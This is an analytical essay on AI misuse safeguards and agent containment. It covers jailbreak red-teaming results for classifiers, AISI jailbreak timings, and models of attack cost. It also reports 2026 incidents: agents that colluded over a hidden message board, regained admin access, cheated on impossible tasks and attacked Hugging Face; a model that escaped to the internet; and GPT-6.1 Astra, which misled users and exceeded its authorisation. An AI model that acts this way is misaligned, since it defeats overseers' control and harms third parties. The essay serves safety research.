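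An attacker with a complicated project needs many answers, so isolated failures of the safeguards are less dangerous. Sharma and colleagues consider a project with many steps and assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, the rate their most successful tester achieved. If the project has ten independent steps, the attacker gets detailed answers to all of them only 0.6% of the time. A universal jailbreak, which works for most forbidden requests, removes this protection because the attacker can use it at every step.

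Anthropic therefore asked its testers to look for universal jailbreaks. This disappointed Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, because a jailbreak that answers only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues have novices in mind, who need help with nearly every step and cannot tell whether an answer is right. Willison's objection is stronger when the attacker is a trained chemist who is missing one step and can check the answer.

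### Anthropic's tests of 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype by red-teaming, which means inviting people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. It chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and about 183 of them took an active part over two months. Their task was to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400.

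None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions, even at half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. At full detail, no report answered more than five. The best tester answered six across all their reports. Sharma and colleagues think the most successful reports mainly exploited the automated grading, so the answers were less useful than their scores suggested.

An installation error caused the result in one report that looked like a universal jailbreak. The error let the system keep sending up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. A large margin in the classifier is little use if the system doesn't stop sending an answer once it has been flagged.

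The researchers then ran a random tenth of the testers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards.

| Safeguards | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Refusal training | 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Most of the protection came from the classifiers. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, so the company could not have deployed it.

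Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports an automated test of an improved version of its classifiers against 10,000 attacks. With refusal training alone, 86% of the attacks succeeded, and adding the classifiers reduced this to 4.4%. The classifiers added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Refusal training thus failed 14% of the time in one test and 86% in the other. The models were different versions, but the choice of prompts probably explains much of the gap, because a failure rate depends on the test set as well as the safeguard. For the automated test, the researchers had removed prompts that didn't work even against a model without safeguards.

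In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a system of this kind for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them had found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic considered another a borderline case.

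The participants had advantages that a real attacker would lack. They learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate suspicious users and repair weaknesses. On the other hand, the challenge lasted only a week and paid out $55,000 in prizes. An attacker who hired people for 3,700 hours at $50 an hour would pay $185,000, which a state or a wealthy group could easily afford.

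The prototype had withstood more hours of attack than this, but with a threshold that blocked nearly half of honest users. The number of hours withstood is a poor measure of a safeguard unless its refusal rate is also known.

### The 2026 successor

Anthropic's later work reduced the compute needed to run the classifiers and tried to make them harder to evade. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found new weaknesses in the 2025 design and replaced its two classifiers with one that scores an answer together with the request that led to it. This change made the system more robust but took 50% more compute to run.

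To save money, they then put a cheap classifier in front of an expensive one, which checks only the conversations the cheap one flags. In the final version, the cheap stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model already computes while writing, so it costs almost nothing to run. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines the probe's score with the classifier's.

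An attacker can defeat this arrangement by fooling the probe alone, since the second stage never checks conversations the probe lets through. The researchers keep the probe's threshold low to make this harder. Combining the scores also helps, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the four designs. A serious jailbreak here gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of a model without safeguards, and a universal one gets it to answer all eight.

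| Design | Attempts by testers | Serious jailbreaks | Of these, universal | Running cost, relative to the 2025 design | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is beyond doubt, but the gain in robustness is less certain because serious jailbreaks are so rare. If the final version still failed as often as the 2025 design, testers would find an average of 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. There is no real evidence that the final version is more robust than the two-stage design without a probe. The questions and rewards also changed between tests.

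Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and the one serious jailbreak took 30 hours to find. They found no universal jailbreaks, but that result needs some caution because it depends on who is testing. Testers in the reward programme also found none in the two-stage design without a probe, but Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

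Some jailbreaks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. Two attacks that could evade the 2025 classifiers lowered this to 32% and 49%. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the difference between the two, because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's ability even less.

### How long experts need

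Anthropic designed these tests of its own safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks several companies' safeguards by agreement with them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so a defender cannot count on the loss of ability that Cunningham and colleagues measured.

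AISI's experts now need longer to find jailbreaks than they used to. They tested two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took them 10 minutes on the earlier system, because a publicly known weakness still worked. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new method. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described this as roughly a 40-fold improvement. The ratio comes from a single pair of systems, so it is weak evidence of the general rate of progress. The increase also started from a very low base, since at $100 an hour the cost of the expert's time rose from about $17 to $700.

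Protection also varies between types of misuse and between systems. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives jailbreak times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. An attacker who can use any of several capable models will choose the least protected one.

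More capable models do not automatically have better safeguards. When AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes the rest mostly to how much effort each company puts into its defences. Bengio and colleagues report that most measures for managing AI risks are still voluntary, so that effort is largely up to the companies.

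AISI also attacked the safeguards of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on all the malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

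Six hours is less than a day's work for an expert, but it is much longer than the 10 minutes that Davies gives for content outside biology. This may mean that stronger safeguards now cover hacking too, although the tests were not designed to be compared.

### Turning hours into an argument about attack cost

Developers cannot tell from a number of hours alone whether a model is safe to release. They can connect the number to the model's safety in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In May 2025 AISI presented a worked example by Clymer and colleagues, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*.

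Any such argument requires estimates of how many people would try to misuse the model, how long they would persist, and how quickly people of their skill find jailbreaks. Suppose that 50 people a year want help with a weapon, that each gives up after 20 hours, and that the chance of finding a universal jailbreak is the same in every hour. If the average time to find one is T hours, each person succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−20/T). If they all share what they find, their efforts amount to a single 1,000-hour search, and one success gives all of them the jailbreak.

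| Average time to find a jailbreak | Expected number of people with one, if each works alone | Expected number, if they share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 9 | 50 |
| 1,000 hours | 1 | 32 |
| 10,000 hours | 0.1 | 5 |

Raising the average time needed for a successful attack from 100 to 1,000 hours removes nearly 90% of the danger if attackers work alone, but about a third if they share what they find. A safety case that multiplies the number of attackers by each one's chance of success can therefore be badly wrong, even if the testers measured the hours correctly.

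The other inputs are also hard to estimate. Bengio and colleagues report that companies have evidence of criminals and state-linked groups already using AI in cyberattacks, so the number of people who would try to misuse it for hacking is clearly not small. There is far less evidence about how many would try to misuse it for biological weapons. The figures for hours come from testers, who may be more skilled than most attackers but have less to gain.

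### Repairing weaknesses before attackers find them

Developers can change their safeguards after release, whereas engineers can rarely change a column after it is built. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) ask when repeated testing and repair would be a sufficient defense.

In their basic model there are N possible attacks. In every round of testing, each attack that still works has at least a probability ε of being among those the defender finds. The defender repairs everything found before the next round, and no later change undoes a repair. An attack then survives t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵗ, which is no more than e^(−εt). The chance that any of the N attacks survives is at most the sum of their separate chances, N·e^(−εt). To bring this down to δ, the defender needs

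t ≥ ln(N/δ) / ε

With 10,000 attacks, a 5% chance of finding each one per round, and an acceptable 1% chance of missing at least one, this gives 277 rounds. Ten times as many attacks would add only 46 rounds, but halving the chance of finding each one would double the total.

The formula's encouraging result, that the number of attacks matters little, assumes that testers can find many attacks in one round. A 5% chance of finding each of 10,000 attacks means finding 500 of them, on average, in the first round. The number of prompts a person could type is finite, but so large that no testing programme could have a 5% chance of finding each harmful one.

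Repairing every attack is more realistic if each repair covers a whole family of attacks. Suppose that testers find one of the 10,000 attacks at random in each round, sometimes one they have already repaired. If they repair only that attack, they need about 98,000 rounds on average to repair all 10,000. If the attacks fall into 100 equal families and each repair covers a family, they need about 520 rounds.

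The set of attacks may also keep growing, for example because new models accept longer conversations. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the defender will then still repair each attack eventually, but may never have all of them repaired at once. Suppose 10 new attacks appear each round, and the defender has a 5% chance per round of finding each open one. An attack then stays open for 20 rounds on average. However long the defender continues, about 200 attacks are open at any moment, and an attacker needs only one.

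Majumdar and Chavan acknowledge that their assumptions about repair are strong. A filter may block one wording of a request and miss another, and further training can weaken a model's existing protection. They recommend testing every update against all the attacks found so far and on harmless requests that it must not block.

### When searching for a jailbreak stops paying

A defender who cannot remove every weakness may still be able to make the search unprofitable. In Majumdar and Chavan's second model, an attacker and a defender race to find the same weakness. The attacker chooses an effort a, which costs c per unit, and finds the weakness at a rate of r·a. The defender finds it at a rate m. If the attacker wins, the jailbreak is worth v per unit of time until the defender repairs it, which takes 1/μ on average. The attacker's expected gain is

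(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − c·a

For a very small effort, the chance of winning the race is about ra/m, so the gain is about a × (vr/(μm) − c). Further effort brings diminishing returns, so if a little searching does not pay, more will not either. The attacker therefore gives up if

m × μ ≥ v·r / c

The table uses the paper's illustrative values, for which the right-hand side is 4.

| Defender's discovery rate (m) | Repair rate (μ) | Chance that the attacker wins | Expected time the jailbreak is usable |
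|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 29% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 2 | 29% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Faster repair reduces the attacker's chance of winning as much as faster discovery does, because it makes winning less valuable. It also ends the damage sooner when the attacker wins anyway.

This fits an attacker who needs the model continuously, such as a criminal who uses it to break into one company after another. It fits much less well when the attacker wants instructions for a weapon, because an attacker who has copied the answers still has them after the jailbreak is fixed. The jailbreak's value then hardly depends on how long it lasts.

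### Accounts, sharing and automated search

Monitoring makes a long search harder, because most attempts fail and failures can attract attention. If a company closed an account after 20 flagged attempts, an attacker who needed 198,000 attempts, all of them flagged, would use up 9,900 accounts. The difficulty then depends on how hard it is to open a new account, and an attacker can avoid much of it by practising on a similar system elsewhere.

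Rewards for reporting jailbreaks help the company find weaknesses early, and classifiers it can retrain quickly shorten the time a published jailbreak stays useful. Neither does much against a jailbreak that its discoverer keeps secret and uses sparingly.

Sharing lowers the cost of an attack most. The 10-minute attack in AISI's tests was that quick because someone else had already found the method and published it. Automation may soon have a similar effect. Some of Anthropic's testers in 2025 used other language models to help develop attacks, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software could do for $1 what an expert does in an hour for $100, the cost of an attack that takes an expert seven hours would fall from $700 to $7.

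Developers can also automate their search for attacks, and Anthropic already trains its classifiers partly on model-generated attacks. Whether automation gives attackers or defenders the greater advantage probably depends on who runs the search first and how quickly developers fix the weaknesses it finds.

### Models that anyone can download

Most of these defences disappear if a developer publishes a model's weights. Users can run the model without the classifiers, and AISI reports that basic techniques cheaply remove refusal training. The developer cannot close accounts or fix copies that people have downloaded. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to attack than closed ones.

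A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. This is a capability margin, and its size depends on how much further training an attacker needs to restore the knowledge. In 2025 AISI saw early evidence that the method could remove harmful abilities while keeping useful ones. In October 2026 it reported that filtering was effective and selective in open-weight models that work with proteins, but that the protection did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. An attacker with suitable data and some computing power may therefore be able to restore what the developer left out.

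Even a perfect safeguard on a closed model would keep a given hacking ability from attackers only until an open-weight model caught up. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI calls the time before open models catch up an "adaptation buffer". Defenders can use it to prepare, for instance by using the same closed models to find and repair flaws in their own software.

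## AI agents as the source of the load

Refusal training and classifiers are meant to stop people from misusing a model. An AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser, can also do damage that nobody asked for. Its developer therefore has to contain it, and the safety margin needed depends on whether the agent's unwanted actions are more like random loads or deliberate attacks.

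*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) classifies risks by intent. It assigns deliberate attacks to AI security and unintended harm to AI safety, including harm from a model whose goals differ from those its developer intended. The paper's checksum example shows why this choice matters. A checksum is a short number calculated from a message and sent with it so that the recipient can detect changes caused by noise on the line. A randomly garbled message passes a 32-bit checksum about once in four billion times, but someone who alters the message on purpose can calculate a new checksum and pass every time. An agent that alters a file to finish its task could do the same without meaning to attack anyone.

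### Yudkowsky's argument about search

In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) describes security professionals as people who can't enter a shop without noticing how they might shoplift. When he opened a toy ant farm and found a card for ordering the ants, he realised that the company would send live ants to any address he gave.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied this way of thinking to AI in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by MIRI. One character imagines a program with about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, of which 10¹⁰⁰ make it misbehave. Trying a billion random inputs a second for the age of the universe would have about a 1 in 10²²⁷³ chance of hitting one, but someone who understands the program may still find one.

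The character explains that what matters "isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part". Any process that selects strongly for an outcome, hostile or not, can push a system into states that chance would never reach. Rainwater does this in a small way when it runs to the spot where a flat roof sags. An agent that searches hard for a route to its goal will tend to find the gaps in its constraints if a route leads through them, so a failure rate measured under ordinary conditions may be a poor guide to how often those constraints will fail.

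Yudkowsky would rather remove an assumption than add barriers to protect it. For example, storing only a one-way hash of each password lets a computer check passwords without being able to recover them. This is better than encrypting a password file and hiding the key, then encrypting that key and hiding another, because an intruder who can read the first two hidden files can probably read the rest. For AI, he recommends letting a system use only methods its operator has approved, instead of forbidding the ones known to be dangerous. He also says developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded.

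His follow-up, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, adds that the designers of a very novel system cannot look up good practice and have to invent it.

### Pope's reply

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope (2023) argues that security is a poor guide to machine learning. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a model with little loss of performance, or double its size and still train it successfully, whereas similar changes would ruin a cipher or destroy a rocket.

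Pope's main objection is that training has no opponent. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. But if a training method has a 99% chance of giving a model good values, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model, will not change to defeat it. Users try to jailbreak ChatGPT, but the model does not try to jailbreak itself. Pope also points out that pain or starvation could make anyone act badly. Decent people try to avoid such situations, and he thinks developers can train an AI to do the same.

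Pope uses 99% to mean the chance that training produces a well-behaved model, and the figure is reassuring only in that sense. A model that behaves well in 99% of its tasks is much less safe, because if a developer ran 20,000 copies of it on one task each, about 200 would misbehave.

Pope concedes that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary, and both he and Yudkowsky want to avoid building one. They disagree about how easily ordinary training produces a system that works against its constraints. Pope argues that a model trained to predict text does not want text to be predictable, just as water runs downhill but doesn't dig out lakebeds to get lower.

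Pope also thinks security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children. A commenter on his essay replied that it does help with children who are intelligent and independent-minded.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the pessimistic case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book relies on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. The complaint also has some force against the 2017 dialogue, since nobody then had the capable agents that could be observed extensively by the summer of 2026.

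### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 had used an unsanctioned message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

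Agents given tasks that were impossible by mistake began looking for ways to cheat, and they soon worked out the answers. But they had read the paper describing the test, and their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

Willison calls the incident an "accidental cyber-attack", and much of it looks like an accident. Nobody at OpenAI had intended to set impossible tasks or to give the agents a way to communicate, but the system they used for messages was not designed to keep its users apart. OpenAI had not switched on the check the agents were worried about, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. The attack also slowed partly by luck, because many of the agents, including its main coordinators, stopped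 at the same moment on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why.

Other features of the agents' behavior fit a search for the weakest point. On 6 July, before these experiments began, OpenAI erased an earlier set of messages. It had also dealt with a flaw that had given agents administrator access to the shared system. Agents started work on the evening of 7 July, were exchanging messages again by the next afternoon, and had regained administrator access by 13 July. They pursued several routes at once. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within the day. Independent errors would not have converged on one opening like this. Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing so they could run experiments for the others.

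The two explanations are compatible. Mistakes at OpenAI created the gaps, and the agents searched until they found them. In Yudkowsky's terms, a strong search does this without hostility. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined it because they expected it to help the group's attempts to cheat.

Pope's comparison with water does not describe these agents well. They built easier versions of many of the impossible tasks and tried and failed to get the test to use them, which comes close to digging out the lakebed. But Pope's example was a model trained to predict text. Developers now also use a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score.

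Pope's account of the cause holds up better. He argues that developers can prevent bad habits by not rewarding bad actions, though he admits this is hard when nobody knows exactly what a scoring system rewards. If a task is impossible, cheating is the only way to score. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so it is unclear how much improving the tasks would have helped. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards in training in May. If cheating worked during training, it would have been reinforced, and the lack of an opponent in training would be less reassuring than he suggests.

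The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their account.

Developers can check whether unsanctioned actions are independent errors by counting how many runs contain them. If agents take 20 such actions in 100 runs, and the actions are scattered at random, about 18 runs should contain at least one. If only 10 do, chance is an unlikely explanation. An agent that takes one unsanctioned action may be more likely to take another, or a few of the tasks may prompt them. In either case, the average number of actions per run would be a misleading measure of the risk.

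Averages are even more misleading when agents can communicate, just as they are when people share jailbreaks. Suppose 1 agent in 10,000 finds a gap. If 20,000 agents are isolated, about two get through, but if they can share what they find, all 20,000 may.

### A load that grows with each model

A margin protects against an attacker whose resources have a known upper limit. The developer of an AI agent can set some of these limits by deciding how many agents to run, for how long and with which tools. It has less control over the agents' skill, because each new model is usually better at finding flaws than the last.

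Suppose a containment system has a gap that one of today's agents would need 10,000 hours to find on average, with the same chance of success every hour.

| Agents searching at once | Average time until one finds the gap | With a model that searches four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 months | 3.4 months |
| 100 | 4 days | 1 day |
| 1,000 | 10 hours | 2.5 hours |

A developer that tested the system with one agent for a week would have less than a 2% chance of noticing the gap. Real agents duplicate each other's work, so large groups would probably be slower than the table suggests. But groups that divide up the work can also do things no single agent could.

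Longer runs also increase the load. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model trained for long tasks had failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Deterrence helps little, because an agent does not fear prison and may not even protect its own score.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. It has therefore raised its security requirements as its models have become better at hacking, despite the significant costs and delays this causes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

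The defence can become more capable too. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. That could keep the margin from shrinking, provided the defending models do not share the weaknesses of the agents they watch. Agents joined the July attack quickly, which is a reason to doubt that copies of one model would provide independent checks.

Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improve (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that the attack was a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

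### Safety cases before training continues

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its controls. In September an internal research model still exploited a misconfiguration and briefly gained limited internet access. The company again stopped training its most capable models. It also withheld a separate model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had misled users about its actions and done more than they had authorised, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

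On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposed that developers should have to document their safety measures in a structured way, ideally as a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Safety cases normally concern deployment, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), but OpenAI wants one while the model is still in training. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

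The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the guidelines would require:

- Developers should check training tasks for flaws and penalise models that exploit them, which is close to Pope's advice.
- They should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) with saved versions of the model they are training, and keep records that agents cannot alter.
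- A monitoring system should alert a person and automatically pause a run before it causes harm.

Using the model itself to test its sandbox helps with the problem of a growing load, because the test gets harder as the model improves. But a saved version is weaker than the model that later training will produce, and a run of failed escape attempts doesn't rule out a low success rate. If the true rate were 1%, 300 independent attempts would still all fail about 5% of the time, and 20,000 attempts would produce about 200 escapes. Ordinary agents mostly do not try to escape, so the real number should be lower, but in July many agents turned to unsanctioned methods without being told to.

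Monitoring might have limited the July attack. OpenAI's August rules aim for an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot dismiss a serious alert within another 30 minutes. The main message board had 53 agents after three hours, and the attack on Hugging Face began more than a day later. Yudkowsky warned against relying on an operator to react faster than a disaster develops, which is an argument for pausing by default.

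OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access, Jaspreet Singh reported for Reuters in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Cutting the connection is closer to hashing passwords than adding another filter would be, but it works only if the isolation holds. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research announced they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

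The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. It had also concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

Mowshowitz thought the September proposals would be a large advance if OpenAI carried them out fully, but did not know whether they would be enough. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, he was more critical of the arrangements for outside scrutiny. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports,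 but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that they would have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.
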